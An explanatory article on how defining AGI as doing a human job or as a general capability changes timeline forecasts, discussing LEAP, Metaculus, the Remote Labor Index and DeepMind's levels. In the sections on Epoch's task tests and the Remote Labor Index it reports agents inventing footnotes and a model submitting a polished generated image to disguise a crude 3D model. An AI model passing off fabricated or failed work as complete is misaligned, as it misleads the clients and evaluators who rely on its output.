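# Defining AGI as doing a human job or as a general capability, and what the choice does to timeline forecasts

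## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, but the term has never had an agreed definition. George Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A timeline forecast for AGI gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, or a set of such probabilities for many dates.

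Two people who expect the same progress in AI can give different probabilities of AGI by 2035 if they define AGI differently. Suppose Ruth and Imran have read the same papers, trust the same tests and expect the same machines in the same years. Ruth says 60%, because she means an AI that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional. Imran says 25%, because he means one that can do any paid work at all, including plumbing and nursing. Both would say 60% under Ruth's definition and 25% under Imran's, so no experiment could settle the difference. The average of their answers, 42.5%, is not their probability of AGI under either definition.

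### Event, date, probability and a way to tell

To be marked right or wrong later, a forecast has to state the event, the date, the probability, and how to tell whether the event has happened. Published forecasts often leave some of these out. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with the line "AGI 2027", which gives only a name and a year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that Benaich, unusually, does grade the previous year's predictions. The latest tally was two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Benaich requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but he has written down no conditions for AGI, so this rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027".

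For a forecast with all its parts there is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

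- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert put the probability of that happening before 2100 at 80%. Strictly, then, the panelists were forecasting their colleagues' future opinion, and the panel might agree before or after machines meet the definition. The article also words that definition inconsistently. In a footnote, AGI must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is considerably harder than beating the 90th percentile.

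Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses tests to define a "general AI". Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test. Judges in that test can use text, images and audio and try their best to identify the machine, and Metaculus staff decide whether the test was well designed. Criteria like these make a question answerable, but they also partly determine which event is being forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that a platform has to narrow "AGI" to something checkable. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to hit.

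The problem with leaving out a definition became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a forecast that names a test and a threshold also needs to specify how the test will be run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have been right or wrong depending on which software counted.

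Sarma and colleagues stress that no forecast of AGI has ever resolved, so nobody can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

### Conditional probabilities

An unconditional probability covers every way the world might go. A conditional probability covers only the cases in which some stated assumption holds. If A is the event and C the assumption, the two fit together like this:

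P(A) = P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × P(not C)

It is easy to overlook the assumption behind a forecast. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. How much the assumption matters depends on how likely a slowdown is. As a made-up example, suppose the event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 47.5%, so an event that is likely if there is no slowdown is slightly unlikely overall.

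LEAP's dates depend on a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers, and medians do not multiply exactly. The unconditional even-odds date therefore falls somewhere in the later 2050s. Lee gives the panel's median as 2050 without mentioning the condition, and the figure tends to be quoted that way.

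### The median and the spread

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster who gives the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening has no median date for it. The median also doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus median for a general AI was November 2030, with a 25% chance that it comes before March 2028 and a 25% chance that it comes after October 2036. The later of these dates is more than twice as far from the median as the earlier one. This is to be expected, since a project can finish decades late but only a few years early.

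When a forecast has a long tail of later years, its most likely year (the mode) usually comes before its median. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, caused some confusion on this point. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the team set the story near their modal year, while their medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, but 2027 remained the modal year and the setting.

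Estimating the probability of AGI by 2035 requires a forecast's spread as well as its median, because the median gives only the date by which the probability reaches 50%. The Metaculus figures imply a probability of a little under 75% for a general AI by the end of 2035. For a "weakly general" AI, they imply more than 75%, with a median of September 2027 and an upper quartile of November 2029. The figure for LEAP's experts is below 20%. The gap between LEAP and Metaculus surely reflects differences in opinion as well as definition, because different people were answering.

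### When one definition entails another

Definition A entails definition B if any system that meets A must also meet B. In that case, A cannot be more likely than B to be met by any given date, and A's median date cannot be earlier than B's. Readers can use this rule to compare forecasts of different events without knowing anything about AI.

The reason is a matter of counting futures. Every future in which something has met A by a given date is also one in which something has met B by then. There may be further futures in which something has met B and nothing has yet met A. So:

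P(B by the date) = P(A by the date) + P(B but not A by the date)

The final term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. On A's median date, the probability of B is at least 50%, so B's median date is the same or earlier.

Ruth and Imran's meanings stand in this relation. An AI that can do any paid work can do any desk job, so "all paid work" is A and "desk work" is B. Since the two agree about the facts, one table serves for both:

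| By the end of | Desk work (B) | All paid work (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 5% |
| 2035 | 60% | 25% |
| 2040 | 75% | 50% |

Ruth's 60% for desk work by 2035 is the sum of 25% for futures where AI can do all paid work and 35% for futures where it can do only desk work. Her median is 2040 for all paid work and between 2030 and 2035 for desk work. If she had given 70% for all paid work by 2035 and kept 60% for desk work, the desk-only futures would have a probability of minus 10%, which is impossible.

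The rule applies only to one person's probabilities under one set of assumptions. Imran can still be more hopeful about all paid work than a third person is about desk work. The rule also doesn't hold for medians that are each conditional on their own event happening, as LEAP's is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to fast progress, with desk-work AI in 2030 and all-work AI in 2032, and a 60% chance to slow progress, with desk-work AI in 2060 and all-work AI never. The median for all-work AI, given that it happens, is 2032, and the median for desk-work AI, given that it happens, is 2060. The harder event has the earlier median, even though the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, because the median for all-work AI excludes the slow futures, where it never comes.

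One definition entails another only if this follows from the definitions themselves. Many people expect an AI that can do all desk work to master robotics soon afterwards, but that is a prediction and may be wrong. Where neither definition entails the other, the definitions don't determine which forecast should be earlier. Even where one does, they don't determine how far apart the forecasts should be. The median forecasts may be the same, or they may be 69 years apart, as they were for two definitions in a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

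### Capability, deployment and transformation

Two forecasters can agree on what the machine must be able to do and still be waiting for different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- *Capability existence* is the first time a system with the given ability exists anywhere, most likely inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment* is the point at which widely used products or workflows include that ability.
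- *Societal transformation onset* is the point at which AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right. A fifteen-year gap is plausible by historical standards. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues do not assume that AI will follow the same pattern, because software can spread almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

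The entailment rule puts the stages in order for a single system, because a system must exist before anyone can deploy it. The order may not hold across different systems. For example, "AI transforms the economy" does not entail AGI, because weaker systems might transform the economy first, and some forecasters expect them to.

Many definitions fall between stages. LEAP tells its panelists to count a system only if it is commercially available and under a cost ceiling. This requires more than for the capability to exist, but no employer needs to have bought the system. Metaculus asks when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a general AI. A laboratory that built such a system and kept it secret would have reached Sarma and colleagues' capability stage, but would not have met LEAP's or Metaculus's criteria. Definitions also mattered in wargames that RAND ran in 2024,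 where participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### The disagreement that definitions leave

Sarma and colleagues suggest that if everyone wrote their definitions down, some of the disagreement over timelines would disappear, but not all of it. Their own paper defines "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. In the summary, it means machines that outperform humans at every task. In the list of definitions, it means systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Machines that meet the first definition could presumably meet the second too, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, and a forecast date for one is not a forecast date for the other.

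Yet they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is fixed. An exchange from November 2026 is a clear example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Largely on that evidence, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts their definition and starts from the same METR report, whose findings he had earlier largely confirmed, but disagrees about the world and thinks the event unlikely. His main objection is that METR measured the automation of AI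 research. Extending that automation to every other field may have to wait for data from outside AI research, and METR's findings do not show how long that would take.

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreements to a few questions of fact: whether more computing power and data will get present methods to AGI, how quickly capable AI spreads through the economy, and how quickly it improves once it reaches human level. They call people who doubt that present methods will suffice "paradigm shift advocates". Here a paradigm is a way of building AI, and the shift may be small or large. Some of these people expect targeted improvements to deep learning to be enough, while others expect a more radical departure from current methods. A new AI paradigm in the full sense would be a method as different from today's large language models as those were from what came before. Thomas Kuhn, who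 made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous, meant an upheaval in the basic concepts of a science, such as the one relativity brought to physics. Sarma and colleagues also use the word in Kuhn's sense when they suggest that AI forecasting may still be "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its practitioners do not yet share standards of evidence. A forecaster can believe that AGI requires a new way of building AI without believing that AGI would bring about upheavals in science, or the reverse.

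## AGI as the ability to do a human job

A job-based definition counts an AI as AGI when it can do the work of a specified person, occupation or share of occupations. Such definitions appeal to forecasters because they don't require a theory of intelligence. Employers already judge whether people do their jobs properly and could judge a machine by the same standard. But "doing a job" can mean many things, so forecasters who all define AGI by work can still disagree as much as Ruth and Imran do.

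### From the employment test to the remote worker

This approach dates back to at least 1947, when Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the ACE, a computer then being planned, could be made to do "any job that could be done by a human computer". *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of wordings from 1947 to 2025, opens with this standard. A human computer was a person who did calculations for a living, so the standard covered only one occupation. A definition based on a single job depends heavily on which job is chosen, since machines have entirely taken over this one and nobody considers a pocket calculator AGI.

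In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage in which he says that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress as "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", so the test gives a percentage as well as a pass. His sample jobs, taken from an American job listing, include paralegal, computer programmer and geographer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and replied that "humans do all of those things".

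Later in the same paper, Nilsson relaxed the test. He decided that it did not matter whether employers had automated the jobs, only "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". One of his reasons was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. A footnote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) points to the change.

MIRI preferred this test to three others it considered: holding a long conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree. It suggested drawing up a fixed list of important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and counting how many the machine passes. No single person could pass them all, which seems unfair to the machine, but MIRI expected an AGI to train itself for each exam much faster than a person could. Nilsson too hoped for one general system that could learn thousands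 of jobs, but under his wording a thousand separate programs, one for each occupation, would also pass.

In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Compared with Nilsson's test, this definition requires less of the work ("most" of it) but a higher standard ("outperform" instead of "acceptably"), and it adds autonomy. It names no jobs. OpenAI also promises in the charter that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a timeline forecast with a median less than two years away, and the people making it would first have to agree on which work counts. OpenAI's more recent statements are looser. Its chief executive, Sam Altman,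 wrote in 2025 that AGI was "a weakly defined term", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could take on and train much as it would a new employee. The agent would message colleagues, use the company's software, and finish on its own a project that would take a person weeks. Weaker systems are useful only after a company has rearranged its work around them, whereas a drop-in worker can fill a role that already exists for a person. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the economic effect to come rather suddenly once such workers exist.

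METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and impacts, defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even complicated projects that last for months. The LEAP panel's definition, which sets a percentile and a cost limit, is of the same kind.

### What a job-based definition has to settle

These definitions differ in at least eight ways. In each row of the table below, anything that meets the right-hand version also meets the left-hand one if the rest of the definition stays the same, so by the entailment rule the right-hand version can't have the earlier date.

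| Setting | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Whose job | One stated occupation | That occupation and all others |
| How much of it | Most tasks | Every task |
| Standard | Typical worker | Top worker |
| Physical work | Left out | Included |
| Cost | No limit | No more than a human costs |
| Supervision and set-up | People prepare and check the work | The AI learns the job and works alone |
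| Reliability | One good result | Months without serious failure |
| Feasibility or adoption | A machine could do the work | Employers use it for the work |

The rule stops working when each of two definitions is stricter than the other on some rows. Nilsson's test includes dishwashing but requires only acceptable work, while METR's definition leaves out dishwashing but requires expert-level work. The definitions alone don't determine which will be met first, because that depends on whether it is harder to build robots that do manual work acceptably or to match experts at office work.

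A job is a bundle of tasks, so an AI that can do 95% of the tasks in every occupation might still be unable to do any occupation in full, if employers can't do without the remaining 5%. Definitions that give a share of whole jobs, such as the blogger Scott Alexander's "90% of knowledge work jobs", are therefore harder to meet than definitions that give the same share of tasks.

*Consequences of automating remote work*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the size of this difference. It used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. GPT-4o labelled about 34% of tasks as ones that people can do remotely, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.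 That study was done during the pandemic, when employers and customers accepted substitutes such as video appointments with doctors, so its standard for remote work was probably lower.

On any of these counts, remote work is less than half of American work. If "most" in OpenAI's charter means more than half, and "work" includes physical work, then an AI that outperformed people at every remote task and nothing else would not be AGI. People often treat the drop-in remote worker definition as interchangeable with the charter's, but the charter's wording, taken literally, also requires some robotics.

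"Human level" barely specifies how well a machine must do the work. In a survey of experts for a 2014 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A typical human has never practised most professions and would do them badly, so this is a low bar if taken literally. The bar is much higher if the phrase means a typical member of each profession, and higher still under METR's expert standard or LEAP's 90th-percentile standard. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans.

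A definition of AGI without a cost limit counts a system that does an accountant's work even if it costs a million dollars a month. Such a system would show that AI can do the work, but it would be too expensive to take clients from accountants. Cost limits matter most in the first months after a capability appears, when it is usually most expensive.

It is harder to say how much supervision to allow, because human workers need it too. In April 2026 companies could already subscribe to an "AI employee" called Junior. *Meet the new AI coworker who won't stop snitching to your boss* (The Star, 2026) quotes the head of a Japanese tax technology firm that uses Junior for tax research and for monitoring regulations. The firm treats it "like a new employee", decides what it can and can't touch, and supervises its work. Someone who allows that much supervision could say that AI was already doing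 a job there, but someone who requires the AI to work unsupervised could not. A reasonable compromise is to allow the AI as much supervision as a human contractor would get.

Suppose an AI gets through 99% of working days without a serious mistake, and that mistakes on different days are independent. Its chance of avoiding one for a month (20 working days) is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and for a year (250 days) about 8%. To have a 78% chance of avoiding one for a year, it would need to cut its mistakes to a tenth, getting through 99.9% of days without one. People also make serious mistakes, and usually keep their jobs because they or their colleagues notice in time. A fair definition would therefore compare the AI's uncaught mistakes with a person's instead of demanding none.

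Requiring adoption lengthens a forecast by the time employers take to start using a machine that can do the work, including any delay from law or custom. Some definitions go further and measure money instead of work. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. It argues that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. That criticism fits this agreement well but fits Nilsson's test poorly. Profit is also a flawed forecasting target, because a popular product that can't do anyone's whole job might reach $100 billion, and a system that can do every job might not if competitors drove its price down.

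### "An AI that can do my job"

Aschenbrenner gives the shortest job-based definition in Situational Awareness, where AGI is "an AI system that could fully automate my or my friends' job", by which he means the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He complains that people have watered the term down to mean a very good chatbot. A few paragraphs before this definition, however, he describes the AGI he thinks is on course for 2027 as able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", meaning all jobs that people can do remotely.

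Automating AI research is a different event from automating every remote job. An AI that can do every remote job can do an AI researcher's, so the second event can't be more probable than the first. Aschenbrenner connects them by predicting that automated researchers would quickly solve whatever problems remained. If he is right, the two events would happen at almost the same time. Tadepalli's objection to the forecasts for 2027 applies to this prediction, since automating AI research may not supply the data that other fields need.

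The personal version is useful because it is concrete and the speaker is an excellent judge of whether it has been met. A lawyer knows things that job descriptions and exams mostly leave out, such as which clients need a phone call instead of an email and which clause in a standard contract always causes trouble. If an AI handled the lawyer's work for a month, the lawyer would notice if something was missing.

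The trouble is that "my job" refers to something different whenever a new person says it. Take a translator, a manager and a theoretical physicist who agree about everything to do with AI. The translator works alone on documents, and clients judge the result by reading it. The manager hires people, settles quarrels and answers for a team's results over a year. The physicist chooses problems that may take years, and has to notice when one isn't worth finishing. Suppose that the three share these invented probabilities for the end of 2035:

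| Which of the three jobs AI can do | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Only the translator's | 30% |
| The translator's and the physicist's | 15% |
| The translator's and the manager's | 10% |
| All three | 25% |

Each of them gives a probability of "AGI by 2035", defining AGI as an AI that can do their own job. The translator adds the last four rows and gets 80%, the physicist adds the third and fifth and gets 40%, and the manager adds the fourth and fifth and gets 35%. An outsider would think the translator was an enthusiast and the other two were sceptics, although all three agree on every row. If the physicist retrained as a translator, their probability of AGI would double without any news about AI.

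The three answers average about 52%. This is the share of the three jobs that the three people expect AI to be able to do, but like Ruth and Imran's average, it isn't a probability of AGI. A survey that asked thousands of people when AI would be able to do their jobs would have the same problem, because its results would depend partly on which jobs the respondents had.

The meaning also changes over time for a single speaker. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and labour, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Within a profession, the change can be much quicker, because people hand over the tasks AI does well and spend their time on the rest. The date when AI can do a job as it exists at that time is therefore normally later than the date when it can do today's version of the job, which is a fixed target. LEAP avoids the problem by comparing AI with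 the professionals of 2025.

### Three tasks from one writer's job

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, February 2026) tests the personal version on real work. It argues that standard benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and so provide too little information about jobs. For example, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. The writer instead chose three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it.

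The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model of automation with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to the published paper and the original site. It quickly produced a working page, but many of the page's economic predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing. The hard part was probably the underlying calculation, which is numerically unstable and needs repeated checking against graphs.

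For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article the writer had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The model received the survey data and several earlier articles as examples of style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and gave unsupported explanations. The writer then sent about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would. The revised draft fixed some faults but introduced others, and the writer concluded that it would be easier to start again.

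The third task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter platform, Substack, takes the writer about two hours of tedious work. Claude, running in a browser, could not copy and paste the whole text. It copied one block at a time and, after a restart, began reading the document screenshot by screenshot. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, transferred the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

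A different problem stopped the agents on each task: a difficult calculation, many small failures of accuracy and taste, and clumsy use of a screen. The last result is the most useful for judging the personal definition, because the agents failed most thoroughly at the task the writer found most mechanical. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. A worker who can tell whether AI has done the job can still misjudge which part it will do last.

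The writer also forecast when AI would succeed at each task, on the first try apart from the two rounds of comments on the article:

| Task | By the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Doing the job requires all three tasks, including writing the article. The writer's probability of an AI that can do all three can therefore be no more than 5% by the end of 2026 and no more than about 50% by early 2029. The 2029 probability would be lower unless any AI that could write the article could certainly do the other two tasks. The date for a whole job is generally later than the date for its hardest listed task.

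The three tasks were also only part of the job. The writer expects to move on to other work as AI takes them over. In the writer's podcast example, if AI learns to prepare better questions than the staff, the staff will contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. The writer expects this shift to continue for a handful of years after 2029, until AI can do everything. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job will tend to be too early if they are based on when it will master a single activity.

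*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published in the same newsletter ten months earlier, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Some of the gap between the two forecasts may come from the difference between automating one writer's job and automating all remote jobs. But different people made the forecasts at different times, so the gap can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

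### The Remote Labor Index

One person's tasks are a small and personal sample. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to sample real remote work much more widely in *Remote Labor Index*. The index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Each has a written brief, the client's input files and a human professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the mean to 28.9 hours and about $633.

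To choose the projects, Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. They also removed work that their web-based viewer couldn't display well, such as back-end programming. That left 43 categories. They advertised in each, hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of past work. They then discarded projects that required dealing with other people or whose finished work was in proprietary formats that the viewer couldn't easily show. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories.

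An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Trained human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether it "would be accepted by a reasonable client as the commissioned work". The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

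In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that within eight months Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two later versions of Claude Fable 5, so the 15.8% figure doesn't measure the newest agents. The agents that failed the Epoch writer's tasks were even older, so their failures don't show what agents can do now.

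Part of the rise may come from changes in the test set-up rather than better models. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would. The same model can pass or fail depending on how much equipment and checking the tester provides (see the supervision and set-up row of the table).

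Whether an AI meets the definition can also depend on cost. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median of $200 that people had charged. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, including the failed attempts ($150 divided by the success rate of 0.158). That is an upper limit, because many attempts cost less, but it shows how an AI could be getting close to meeting a definition with no cost ceiling while still being far from meeting one that has a ceiling.

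The choice of tasks matters at least as much. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences between the two benchmarks to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval's tasks are not especially short, taking experts about seven hours on average. But Mazeika and colleagues describe the skills it measures as writing, web search and administration, which AI already does relatively well, while much of their Remote Labor Index is visual or audio work. A forecast that AI will do "most remote work" as well as a professional could have looked nearly fulfilled or far from fulfilled in the same month, depending on which benchmark the forecaster had in mind.

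In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models tested in that round could not do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

### Completing projects and holding a job

*Beyond the Turing Test* frames the question about AI as whether it can "hold down a job". A high automation rate on the index is weaker evidence of that than it might seem, because the index leaves out projects that involved other people and work whose success shows only after weeks, both of which are part of an employee's job. Every project also begins with a complete brief and all the necessary files, whereas much of an employee's skill lies in finding out what the boss wants or realising that the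 assignment is a mistake. Each project ends on delivery, so the agent never has to explain problems discovered later, such as a floor plan that doesn't fit the building.

Failed work can also be hard to notice. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a polished picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save on human evaluators, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. To catch a fake like the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it. An employer who had to check all work this carefully would still need a person to do the checking.

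In other respects the index is harder than a job. No human employee has to design a ring, animate an advertisement and redraw a floor plan, all to a professional standard. A system with an overall automation rate of 15.8% might do about a sixth of the work in every field, in which case it could not hold any job. Or it might do nearly all the work in a few fields and almost none in the others, in which case it might already be good enough for particular occupations. An automation rate for each occupation would help distinguish these cases, though even a rate of 100% in one occupation would not show that the AI could hold the job for a year.

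## AGI as a general capability

A capability-based definition counts an AI as AGI when it has a stated range of cognitive abilities, whatever work people use it for. This is close to what the people who coined the term meant. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book described systems that could solve complex problems in many contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them.

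A forecaster who defines AGI as a general capability has to specify which abilities count, how good the AI must be at each, and which people to compare it with, though they no longer have to specify whose job counts.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate AI systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The result is a grid known as the Levels of AGI. Its general column was empty above the first level when they drew it up:

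| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
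| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. A general system's level is the level it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but it was weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. They count what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. They also think economic value may be a poor measure of abilities such as artistic creativity.

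On a fixed set of tasks, an AI that reaches one level has also reached every level below it, so the median forecast date for Expert AGI can't be earlier than the one for Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier definitions, but they place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Two forecasters who both cite the grid could therefore be forecasting events two levels apart. Even the Competent level requires more breadth than any one person has. A good accountant is much worse at translation, radiography or songwriting than the median person in those jobs, and the AI would have to match the median in all of them.

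The word "most" is the definition's weak point, because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, set a pass mark or decide whether any tasks are compulsory. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 850 of 1,000 tasks would be Competent AGI with a pass mark of 80% but not with one of 90%. They answer that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, so testers should keep adding tasks. A system fails a level when testers find things that people can typically do and it can't, and passes, for practical purposes, when its remaining failures are too unusual to matter. This is a workable way to reject a claim of AGI, but it doesn't give a forecaster a date on which the question resolves.

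Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, later filled in part of the list. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the AI private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the AI beats. This would produce a profile of ten percentiles, but Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would qualify as AGI.

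Their sample consists of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid compares an AI with people skilled at each task. The median adult can't program at all, so their sample sets a much lower bar for specialised skills. But most people would fall short of the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would beat the median on all ten. The real share is larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

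So far the profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to build new tests.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores real systems on ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI.

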